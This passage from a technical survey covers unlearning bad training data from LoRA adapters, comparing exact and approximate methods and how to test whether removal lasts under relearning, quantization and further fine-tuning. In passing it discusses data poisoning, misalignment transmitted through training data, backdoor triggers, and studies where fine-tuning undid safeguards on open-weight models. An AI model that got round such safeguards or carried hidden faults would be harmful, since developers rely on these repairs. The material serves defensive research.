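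Two runs on the same data rarely give identical weights, so the formal definition compares probabilities. Let T(D) be the result of training on a dataset D, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. By the definition in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning is exact if

U(T(D), F) has the same distribution as T(D without F)

Deleting examples from a training run can have more than one correct result. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) deleted the same examples from a training run of the small model Pythia 160M in three ways. The first kept the examples' places in the batches but gave them zero weight, the second dropped them from their batches, and the third repacked the remaining examples into full batches. All three runs used the same retained examples but ended with different model weights.

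Abdullah X also built a system that reproduces one of these runs bit for bit. During the original training, it records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. After a deletion request, it returns to the last copy of the model saved before the first deleted example and repeats the rest of the run without the deleted text. The method was exact for models with up to 2.8 billion weights, although these runs trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

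The replay saves little time when the deleted examples are scattered. If m of them fall at random positions in a single pass over the data, the earliest comes on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the system must repeat a share of about

m/(m + 1)

In a single-pass run, deleting one example means repeating 50% of the training on average, and deleting twenty means repeating 95%. The share is larger with several passes, because every example appears in the first pass. In a five-pass run, deleting one example means repeating about 90% of the training on average.

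An exact deletion may change the model's behaviour very little. In one of Abdullah X's tests, removing 400 of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs hardly altered the model's scores on those questions. The learning rate was very low, so the model may never have learned much from them. A fault can also return because the remaining training data still teaches it, as happened when Epifano retrained without half of the bad medical examples.

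### When exact unlearning is impossible

Retraining requires a clean base model and the retain set, which people who downloaded an adapter seldom have. Subtracting a merged adapter restores the base model only approximately, because of rounding. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, point out that their exact method can't remove anything the pretrained model already contained. Any fault in the base model is therefore present in every new adapter's starting point.

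Retraining an adapter from the old optimiser state brings back some of the deleted examples' influence, because Adam keeps running averages of past gradients. Saved checkpoints, backups and earlier adapter files also retain that influence. Any training examples that the faulty model wrote belong in the forget set too, because even number sequences from a misaligned model can misalign another model trained on them.

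### One adapter for each part of the data

Retraining takes less compute if each example can influence only a small part of the system. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a design called SISA, which divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models never exchange gradients, and SISA combines their predictions by voting or averaging. Deleting an example requires retraining only the model for its shard.

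Suppose N examples are divided evenly among S shards. If the owner handles K random deletions together, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The expected number of examples to retrain on is therefore

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

If the owner instead retrains after each request, the expected total is

(N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)K − K²/(2S)

For 10,000 examples and ten shards, the formulas give:

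| | One deletion | Five deletions, one at a time | Five deletions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all the data | 9,999 | 49,985 | 9,995 |
| Ten adapters, one per shard | 999 | 4,994 | 4,090 |

Sharding cuts the computation tenfold for a single deletion, but only by a factor of 2.4 for five deletions handled together, because they fall in about four different shards on average. Thirty deletions together would take 95% as much computation as complete retraining. A few hundred bad examples scattered at random would affect every shard, so sharding would save no computation. It helps much more if each shard holds the data from one supplier, customer or project, since mistakes often come from the same source.

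SISA reduces retraining further by adding each shard's data in slices and saving the model before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the copy saved just before the affected slice. Even with many slices, this makes a single random deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average.

Each model in a sharded system trains on less data, which lowers accuracy. With ten shards, an image classifier that started from a pretrained model lost about four percentage points on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of object. Classifiers trained from scratch on the much harder ImageNet lost 18.76 points, averaged across the shard counts tested. LoRA fine-tuning is closer to the pretrained case, but a small shard may still hold too few examples of a rare task.

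### Choosing between adapters

Voting works for classifiers, but long written answers rarely match word for word, so text generation requires another way to combine adapters. Fleshman and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of 21 websites, using that site's pages, and used a small retrieval model to choose the best adapter for each prompt. They removed a document by retraining only the adapter for its website.

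This was tested by giving four language models the first half of each document and measuring perplexity on the second half. Perplexity was between 1.4 and 2.9 before purging and between 11.9 and 25.8 after, so the adapters no longer recalled the text. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less compute than training on everything, but the largest website supplied 8% of the documents, so the saving for that website would be closer to a factor of twelve.

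The retrieval model selected the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time. With Llama-2-7B, these errors raised average perplexity from 1.8 to 2.4. Mixing several adapters was usually worse. With Gemma-7B, perplexity was 3.1 for the best match and 588 for a mixture of the top two. The retrieval model is also fitted to sample documents, so deleting one of those means refitting it, which is quick.

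Researchers disagree on how to divide the data. *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2024) groups examples by meaning, so that each adapter can learn from related examples. Kuo and colleagues object that deleting an example could change the groups themselves, and exact unlearning would then require regrouping the data and retraining everything. Dividing the data by source avoids this problem, because an example's source doesn't depend on the other examples.

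### Training the layers in sequence

Retraining can also wait if the owner can switch off the affected part of an adapter. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, developed such a method, called S3T. It trains the adapter in stages:

1. Train the LoRA matrices in the model's last layer on slice 1, with all the other LoRA matrices switched off.
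2. Freeze them, and train those in the layer before on slices 1 and 2.
3. Continue towards the model's first layer, adding a slice at each stage.

The stage 3 matrices depend only on slices 1 to 3. If someone asks to delete an example from slice 3, switching off the matrices from stage 3 onwards leaves exactly the model that existed before training first used that slice. A stage can also cover several layers.

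A deletion from slice 1 would disable the whole adapter. S3T therefore trains several copies with the slices in different orders, such as 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy can still use its training on slices 2, 3 and 4. If a deletion then affects slice 2, the system can use the copy that began with slices 3 and 4. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that having more copies than slices doesn't raise the order of magnitude of the number of deletions the system can handle before complete retraining.

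Training in stages did little harm to accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three Llama models trained this way scored within 0.4 points of models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The largest loss on any of the eight tests was 3.3 points, on truthfulness. These scores were measured before any deletions, and each deletion can leave the system with fewer usable slices.

In an image-classification test with 1,000 deletion requests, deletion took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S3T, and 25 times as long with retraining after every request. With S3T, the owner has to train the extra copies in advance, which makes sense only if they expect many requests.

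### Subtracting one contributor from a merged model

Kuo and colleagues fine-tune the same base model once for each contributor, then merge the updates into one model by adding up the weight changes. They keep only the total, so they don't have to store every update. To delete a contributor, they repeat that contributor's training exactly and subtract the resulting weight change from the total.

With 500 contributors, one deletion requires training on one contributor's data instead of the other 499 contributors' data. Over 500 consecutive deletions, this reduces the total amount of training about 250-fold. But the owner must keep the data until the deletion and repeat the training with the same random choices, software and hardware.

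The main problem is interference between the updates. Kuo and colleagues merged models trained on facts about 200 fictional authors, and the merged model gave the correct answers an average probability of only 0.09. Their remedy, SIFT-Masks, fixes a random sign for every weight before training and lets each contributor change a weight only in the direction of its sign. The system stores a mask of the weights that each contributor changed and applies it when answering for that contributor. This raised the probability to 0.94.

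The masks suit a service that can identify the customer behind each request, but not a general assistant that has to draw on everyone's data at once. At one bit per weight, 500 masks take up about as much space as 16 copies of the model.

Storing the updates as LoRA adapters is simpler. Five hundred adapters the size of the Gemma-2-9B adapter described earlier would take about 18 gigabytes, roughly the size of the base model. An owner who keeps them all can remove a contributor's influence without retraining by leaving that contributor's adapter out of the sum, although the adapters may still interfere with one another.

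### Gradient ascent and its damage

Owners of an ordinary adapter, trained on all the data together, have to choose between full retraining and approximate unlearning. The oldest approximate approach is gradient ascent, which reverses training by raising the loss on the forget set. Most versions also train on retained examples to limit the damage:

loss = −(loss on forget set) + γ × (loss on retain set)

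The constant γ sets the weight of the retained examples. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) uses this objective with an adapter for face recognition.

Ascent damages a model because it keeps making large updates long after the model has stopped giving the answer. If the model gives a token probability p, the loss is −ln p, which has no upper limit, and the gradient with respect to the token's score has size 1 − p. This gradient shrinks towards zero as the model learns the token in ordinary training, but grows as the model forgets it in ascent: it is 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.99 when p is 0.01.

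Each forgetting step also changes entries of B and A that the model uses for the retained examples. The retain term can correct this damage only for the kinds of text in the retain set. *BLADE* (2026) tries to limit the damage by repairing performance on the retain set before each forgetting step and adjusting the balance between forgetting and retention during training.

### Negative preference optimisation

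Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. It adapts DPO, the method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the answers to avoid. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to a whole answer in the forget set, and p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning began. Then

loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The loss can't fall below zero. Compared with plain ascent, NPO multiplies the gradient by

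2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This factor starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.18 when the answer has become ten billion times less likely. For an answer of 50 tokens, that means each token is only about 1.6 times less likely on average. Owners can add the same retain term as before.

NPO still can't determine how a retrained adapter would behave. Such an adapter might give a deleted answer a probability of 30% because it learned similar answers from the retain set. Lowering the answer's probability to 0.1% would then be a new error and a sign that someone had tried to remove the answer.

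### Training on replacement answers

A third objective avoids ascent and trains the model to give something else. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, freeze the base model and train a new adapter on prompts x with replacement answers y:

loss = −average of ln p(y | x)

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Liu and colleagues say that it makes the answers in the training pairs less likely, but minimising it makes them more likely, so the pairs have to contain the replacements and not the answers to remove. For the question "What is the capital of France?", a replacement might be "The capital of France is not Paris" or "The capital of France is Lyon".

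LUNE needs no retain set, and it takes little compute mainly because the set of replacements is small. Each training step still runs through the whole base model. Its weakness is that it adds new influence. One of the paper's examples teaches the model that Venus is the planet closest to the sun. For mistakes in a training set, the natural replacements are the correct answers, so the method amounts to the further training described earlier. That may repair the behaviour, but it doesn't produce the adapter that would have resulted from training without the mistakes.

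### Choosing directions from activations

Several methods from 2026 try to confine the unlearning update to directions that the retained examples hardly use. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, run samples from both sets through the model and collect each layer's outputs. For each direction, they then compute

score = (1 − β) × average squared output on forget set − β × average squared output on retain set

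and start the new adapter in the r directions with the highest scores. Suppose β is 0.5. A direction with average squares of 9 on the forget set and 8 on the retain set scores 0.5, while one with 4 and 0.5 scores 1.75. The method, called ReGLU, prefers the second direction although the forget set uses the first more strongly.

During training, ReGLU also penalises overlap between the columns of B and the main output directions P of the retain set:

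penalty = ‖BᵀP‖²

Even if this penalty reaches zero, the adapter can still change the outputs for retained inputs in other directions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead uses the retain set's activations to build a projection that limits how far a new module can change them.

Xiao and colleagues tested ReGLU on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors. A model learns about all of them, then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10%. The score, forget quality, is the logarithm of a p-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors. A score near zero means the test detects no significant difference between the two models. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term. Inverted hinge loss, which is bounded below, lowers the probability of each original token and raises that of its most likely alternative.

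| Method, Llama-2-7B | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | −2.9 | −14.0 | −16.9 |
| Gradient difference | −3.3 | −13.2 | −13.8 |
| Gradient difference with ReGLU | −0.6 | −12.9 | −13.3 |
| Inverted hinge loss | −2.9 | −14.3 | −16.6 |
| Inverted hinge loss with ReGLU | −0.7 | −5.4 | −1.1 |

All these models kept at least 95% of their general performance on the benchmark. Under that limit, gradient difference alone achieved almost nothing, while ReGLU with the inverted hinge loss did much better. Its 10% result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, assuming the usual base-10 logarithm. At 5%, however, the test still easily distinguished the ReGLU model from a retrained one.

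The scores in different columns aren't comparable. As Abdullah X notes, a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, and it depends on the number of questions. The 1% test has only 40 questions, so even a model that has forgotten nothing scores −2.9. Xiao and colleagues chose the settings with the best unlearning performance for each method. Forget quality requires a retrained model for comparison, and an owner who had one wouldn't need approximate unlearning.

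### Many deletions in a row

Separate directions might also let a model's owner handle repeated deletion requests. In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) train an adapter on each class of images to forget, then subtract it from the model. They keep each new adapter's input directions at right angles to those of the earlier ones. They tested this on a small image classifier that was 60.39% accurate, removing 30 of its 100 classes one after another.

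| Method | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on forgotten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract ordinary adapters | 12.74% | 0.77% |
| Choose adapters with a router | 59.49% | 59.10% |
| Subtract adapters at right angles | 58.06% | 53.83% |

The paper describes its method as effective at unlearning, but the model still recognised most images from the classes it was supposed to forget. This may be partly because the edited layer has limited room for separate updates. It has 64 inputs and each adapter uses up to four directions, so at most 16 adapters can be fully separate. But accuracy on the forgotten classes was still 33.80% after only five deletions. Keeping the updates separate protected the retained classes largely by weakening the deletions.

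### Editing the adapter that holds the data

The effect of these methods depends on where the unwanted information is. If it is in an adapter, unlearning should change that adapter's own B and A matrices. *U-CAN* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this for recommendation systems, using the adapter retrained on the remaining data as the standard to approximate.

U-CAN compares the average activity of each neuron on the two sets:

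risk = max(0, activity on forget set − γ × activity on retain set)

With γ = 1, a neuron with activities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a risk of 0.7, and one with activities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a risk of 0.1. The method also estimates how much each parameter matters to the retained examples, from its size and the activity of its inputs. It then scales down the risky parameters in one step, without training. Wu and colleagues prefer this to deleting them because the same parameters support ordinary recommendations. Scaling still harms those recommendations, but less than deletion does.

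*MAAT* (2026) also edits the trained adapter. It performs gradient ascent on the forget set and, when necessary, projects the gradient to limit changes in the adapter's other outputs. It then sets selected rank directions in the MLP adapters to zero. Neither method can separate contributions from different examples that training has mixed in the same entries, so the result is approximate. But once the edited adapter has replaced the old one, switching the adapter off leaves only the base model, which never saw the fine-tuning data.

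### Hiding knowledge in the base model

A new adapter trained to suppress information in the base model only counteracts that information, which stays in the frozen weights. Suppose the base model gives a secret answer a score of 5 and the only alternative a score of 2, so the secret has a probability of 95%. An unlearning adapter that lowers the secret's score by 6 reduces its probability to 5%. Detaching the adapter returns the score to 5 and the probability to 95%.

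*BLADE* presents this as an advantage, since an owner can easily undo a deletion that went wrong. *MLUBench* (2026), which tests repeated deletions in models that handle both images and text, describes a system that loads an unlearning adapter only when a prompt requires it and otherwise uses the original model. If the system fails to recognise such a prompt, the prompt goes to a model that still has the information.

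Suppressing information with a detachable adapter may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls which adapters are active. It gives no protection when the company publishes the base model and the adapter as separate files, because users can simply leave the adapter out. Merging the two prevents this, but the merged weights are still the old weights plus a correction. Only tests can show whether prompts or further training bring the information back.

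The ReGLU and LUNE experiments train new adapters over frozen weights that already contain the facts, so their results are weak evidence about removing examples from a faulty adapter. It is better not to stack an unlearning adapter on top of a faulty one, since anyone who switches off the unlearning adapter gets the original fault back.

### Comparing the methods

Retraining is usually the best choice when the forget set is known and the adapter trains in hours. Approximate methods make more sense when most of the retain set is lost, when deletion requests arrive too often for retraining, or when the information is in the base model. Subtracting a second adapter trained on the bad examples is also an approximate method and has the limits described earlier.

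| Method | Guarantee | Data needed | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the adapter | Exact | Retain set | Nearly a full fine-tuning run | Faults that the retain set or base model also contains |
| Replay a recorded run | Exact, bit for bit | Retain set, training log, early checkpoint | About m/(m + 1) of a one-pass run | Impossible without records from the original run |
| One adapter per shard | Exact | Retained data in affected shards | 10% of a run for one deletion with ten shards | Lower accuracy; scattered deletions hit every shard |
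| Layers in sequence (S3T) | Exact | None at first; retain set for eventual retraining | Extra copies trained in advance | Fewer usable slices after deletions |
| Merge and subtract | Exact if training is repeatable | The contributor's data | One contributor's training | Interference between many updates |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | None | Both sets | Short training run | Damage to other abilities |
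| NPO | None | Forget set, usually retain set | Short training run | May forget more or less than retraining would |
| Replacement answers (LUNE) | None | Prompts and new answers | Short training run | Teaches new content, sometimes false |
| ReGLU | None | Both sets | Short run plus activation samples | Clearly differs from retraining when forgetting 5% of TOFU |
| Adapters at right angles | None | Examples of each class to forget | Short run per deletion | 54% accuracy on forgotten classes after 30 deletions |
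| Scaling risky parameters (U-CAN) | None | Both sets | No further training | Parameters shared by both sets |

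## Testing whether the effect is gone

An adapter that has stopped giving bad answers may still differ from one that never learned to give them. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should speak of "unlearning" only when the model is indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one trained without the forget set. Teaching a model to refuse a question can be useful, but the bad data may still affect its answers to other questions. In the paper's example, a model stops answering the mathematics problems in a deleted dataset but may keep a general skill it learned from them.

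The repaired model also has to keep matching the other model after a little more training or conversion to a smaller file format. If either brings the fault back, the repaired model still contained something that the other model never had.

### The retrained reference

The best comparison is a new adapter trained only on the retain set, with the same base model and settings. This comparison is most useful for checking a removal method once before relying on it for many later requests.

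The reference also gives the target score, which is often not zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, asked models about the Harry Potter novels and measured how much their answers overlapped with the correct ones. The original model scored 59.4, and a model retrained without the novels scored 28.9, probably because its retain set included a fan encyclopedia about them. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.0, but it also lowered the encyclopedia score to 0.0.

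A test based on a fixed list of answers can miss knowledge the model still has. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the fictional authors in TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark's score improved greatly, yet the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. The test missed this because TOFU scores paraphrases of the answers, and the original wording had kept its high probability.

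Their alternative, FADE, samples answers from both models and checks how probable each model finds the other's answers:

FADE = average of ln(p_ref/p_rep) over the reference's answers + average of ln(p_rep/p_ref) over the repaired model's answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The reference gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the repaired model gives them 10% and 90%. The two averages are 1.03 and 0.79, so FADE is 1.83. Identical models would score zero. Two references trained with different random seeds also differ slightly, so their FADE score shows how much difference to tolerate. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning.

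### Testing without a retrained reference

People who lack the retain set can't train a reference model on it, so they need a substitute. For a detachable adapter, the simplest is the base model with the adapter switched off. It was trained on none of the fine-tuning examples, good or bad, so it is a fair comparison when checking for the fault but a poor one when measuring task performance. A new adapter trained on clean data for the same task, from another source, is closer to one trained on the retain set.

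Some researchers are trying to test deletion without a reference. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks for a suitable measure for deletions from private fine-tuning data, where a retrained model is seldom available. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) tests whether the model still depends statistically on the deleted examples. Without a reference or a good substitute, the owner can report only which tests the adapter passed. Yoon and colleagues would count that as evidence about the adapter's behaviour, not as evidence that the data's influence is gone.

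### Ordinary prompts, then matched ones

Testing starts with ordinary prompts because they are quick to run, and an adapter that still shows the effect on them needs no further testing. The prompts should cover both the adapter's task and unrelated subjects.

The next set of prompts should resemble the bad data, because a model can be misaligned only on prompts that do. For each ordinary prompt, a tester can write one version with the format of the bad examples, one with their topic, one with their typical wording, and one with all three. Comparing each version with the original shows which features bring back the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues built such pairs for their model trained on poisoned fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked to choose historical figures for a dinner party, but 1.4% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt specified a seafood dinner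 party.

An average over a few questions can hide a failure on one of them, so the results for each prompt are worth checking too. In the experiments with insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of bad data, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

### How many answers a test needs

If a model gives bad answers at a rate p, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean result rules out only the rates for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate it still allows is

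p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The last column of the table uses 0.41%, the rate that remained under a coding prompt after GPT-4o's repair.

| Answers, none of them bad | Highest rate still allowed | Chance of missing a rate of 0.41% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 66% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 29% |
| 800 | 0.37% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | below 0.001% |

Many answers to a few prompts are much weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Dubiński and colleagues collected 800 answers from each model, but asked only eight questions. Suppose a fault affects 5% of the prompts people send and appears in 10% of the answers to those prompts. There is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that eight random prompts include none of the affected ones, in which case repeating them would not help. A test with 800 different prompts and one answer to each would miss the fault only 2% of the time.

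If a judge model overlooks one bad answer in ten, 800 clean results are consistent with a rate as high as 0.42%, rather than 0.37%. Testers also need larger samples when the reference model itself makes errors. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 2% from a rate of 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 2,300 answers from each model. Testing won't reveal a backdoor, however large the sample, unless some of the prompts contain its trigger.

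### How fast the behaviour returns

A model can almost perfectly match the outputs of a reference model that never learned an ability, yet still hold that ability in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model until their outputs were almost the same. When they trained both models on some Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference model learned it.

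Another model, which copied the same outputs but started from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from its earlier weights. The pattern was the same when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

A relearning test therefore gives the repaired adapter and the reference the same small amount of related training, then compares them:

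excess recovery = repaired adapter's rate of bad answers − reference's rate of bad answers

If the rates are 12% and 3%, the excess is 9 percentage points. Only the excess suggests that something remained, because any model can learn bad behaviour from new examples.

Leaving out the reference can lead to the wrong conclusion. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers that had lost one of ten classes. Those fine-tuned to forget the class went from 0% accuracy to 32% on average, while those retrained without it reached 33%. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for a sign of hidden knowledge. The comparison can also vary by dataset. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a kind of handwritten digit recovered less than the reference, while those that had unlearned a facial attribute recovered more, though each result comes from a single run.

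In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues found that forgetting in language models was usually easy to reverse. One form of gradient ascent cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to as low as 66.2%, and brief training on that set restored it to about 77%. Their definition of reversible forgetting includes no comparison with a model that never saw the data, so part of this recovery could be new learning. They also saw slower recovery after training on retained and unrelated data, which is harder to explain as new learning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless training data can bring back forgotten content, and attributes this largely to shared syntax.

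It is therefore worth testing with related, loosely related and unrelated data. *BLUR* (2025) provides relearning data at several levels of relatedness for four existing benchmarks. Sheikh's mathematics adapter recovered using examples with almost no mathematics in them, which is another reason to include data that seems irrelevant.

Slow relearning is evidence that the effect is gone only if the adapter still performs its intended task, because a badly damaged model can also relearn slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after attempts to remove hazardous knowledge. Two versions that had kept their general behaviour regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the removed subjects. Versions with widespread changes regained little because their general behaviour had collapsed.

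### Whether lower precision restores the fault

Many people store models at 4 bits per weight to save memory, and this can undo an unlearning method's changes. Zhang and colleagues tested models unlearned with methods that include some protection for the data the model should keep. On average, these models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. The table shows results for the Harry Potter novels. The text score measures how closely a model's continuations of passages from the books match the original text.

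| Model | Text, full precision | Text, 4 bits | Knowledge, full precision | Knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |

After rounding, the retrained model's scores either rose very little or fell slightly, because rounding cannot restore what a model never learned. At full precision, the text scores did not reveal the difference between retraining and gradient ascent.

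The cause is that these methods change each weight very little. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step:

step = largest weight / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the quantization step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 10 to 6. At 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 9.4 and 6.3, so most of the change remains.

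LoRA training usually makes larger changes in fewer directions than full fine-tuning does, and these changes might survive rounding better. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained unlearning adapters for Llama-2-7B, merged them and rounded the result. In their best case on the same novels, both scores were 0.0 at full precision and no higher than 0.14 at 4 bits. But rounding did not bring back the forgotten material in their fully fine-tuned models either. With the same unlearning method, the text score stayed at 0.0 and the knowledge score fell from 34.6 to 23.6. Unlearning with LoRA can therefore survive 4-bit storage, but LoRA may not be the reason.

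Keeping the adapter separate may give a different result from merging it. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) simulated rounding an unlearning adapter to 4 bits and found that forget-set accuracy after gradient ascent rose from 2.8% to 26.2%. They saw no recovery when they merged the adapter into the model and stored the result at 4 bits.

The 8-bit results are not credible. NPO had failed to unlearn, leaving accuracy on the forget set at 63.6%, yet the 8-bit test gave 0% for it and every other method. The paper's own remedy kept the forgotten answers suppressed at every precision, but accuracy on the retained data was only 4.5%, so it had also removed nearly all the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

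Newer methods do better in the papers that introduced them. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, the knowledge score at 4 bits rose by 9.4 points on news articles and fell by 5.4 on books.

If someone merged a faulty adapter and then corrected the merged model with a small update, rounding may erase the correction and leave the fault. This risk doesn't arise with a new adapter trained on clean data over the original base model, because the base model doesn't contain the faulty weights. In either case, the reference should be rounded in the same way as the repaired model.

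### Whether a repair survives ordinary fine-tuning

Owners often keep training a model after repairing it. Two studies tested how this affects model edits, which change a particular fact or behaviour by calculating new weights directly. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts in language models, then fine-tuned the models on reasoning or question-answering data. Edits generally became less effective, but the amount varied widely. The table gives the share of edits that worked, after 100 edits with the MEMIT method and 1,000 with the AlphaEdit method.

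| Model and edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 24% |

An owner who repaired a model by editing its weights can't assume the repair will last through the next round of training. Someone who fears a hidden malicious edit can't count on fine-tuning to remove it either, since half or more of the edits in this table survived LoRA.

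He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, studied text-to-image models and concluded that edits generally fail to persist, even when the later training is unrelated. Edits to a subject's appearance or role did weaken. The evidence on reducing gender bias is less convincing, because the researchers counted any change in the bias score as a loss, even though they define lower scores as less biased. Their largest "degradation" under LoRA was for pictures of teachers, where the score fell from 0.53 to 0.24. Averaged over six professions, the score improved slightly, from 0.55 before LoRA to 0.49 after it.

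Neither study repaired a faulty adapter, but both support repeating the whole set of tests after every later training run.

### How tests overstate durability

A repair can look durable because the tester did not try hard enough to undo it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two methods designed to keep harmful abilities from returning under fine-tuning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. To test one of them, RepNoise, they used the original model, code and data, and changed only the order of the training examples. In two of the settings, the worst of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the same attack made an unprotected one. The original result was reproducible, but it came from a single fixed order.

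The other method, TAR, also failed under some random seeds. Using another implementation of the same training, slightly adjusting its settings, or reformatting the test questions could also reverse a verdict. The protections also had some side effects that the original evaluations missed.

A relearning test therefore needs several runs with different seeds and settings, and the worst result matters more than the average. Lee and colleagues, for example, report the fastest relearning they could produce at each point. Any claim based on the test should also include its limits. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a safe, which may be certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. "No faster relearning than the reference in ten runs on related data" is therefore a better claim than "permanently removed", which gives no limits.

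### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment also suggests a way to make removal last. Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights learns only from those outputs, so it doesn't inherit abilities that remain hidden in the teacher's weights. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean, or multiplication and division, with ordinary unlearning methods, then distilled the resulting model. The students relearned the suppressed skills much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when unlearning had not cleanly suppressed the skill in the teacher.

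Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The student starts as a copy of the unlearned model when α is 0, and from random weights when α and β are both 1. Higher values of α slowed relearning but increased the computation needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation.

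The method worked less well on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. When used to remove hazardous knowledge, it slowed relearning but lowered the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation, since they used an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the model's pretraining data.

The closest equivalent for an adapter is to train a new one, over the clean base model, to copy the repaired adapter's answers. This needs prompts but not the original answers, so it may help an owner who has lost part of the retain set. Lee and colleagues did not test this method. The new adapter would contain none of the old B and A weights, but it would learn any fault still present in the answers, perhaps including ones no reader would notice, as in the experiment with number sequences. For an owner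 who still has clean data, ordinary retraining is simpler and avoids copying the repaired adapter.

### An acceptance checklist

1. **Detection.** The same tests reveal the fault in the unrepaired adapter.
2. **Reference.** The comparison is an adapter retrained without the bad data, with at least two seeds, or the report names the substitute.
3. **Ordinary prompts.** The rate of bad answers is no higher than the reference's. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 different prompts without a bad answer.
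4. **Matched prompts.** The same holds for prompts that share the bad data's format, topic or wording, with a separate result for each group.
5. **Relearning.** In the worst of several runs, the fault returns no faster than the reference learns it.
6. **Precision.** The adapter passes in every format that users will receive, both merged and separate where both are available.
7. **Later training.** The adapter still passes after a typical fine-tuning run, and the owner repeats the tests after each real update.
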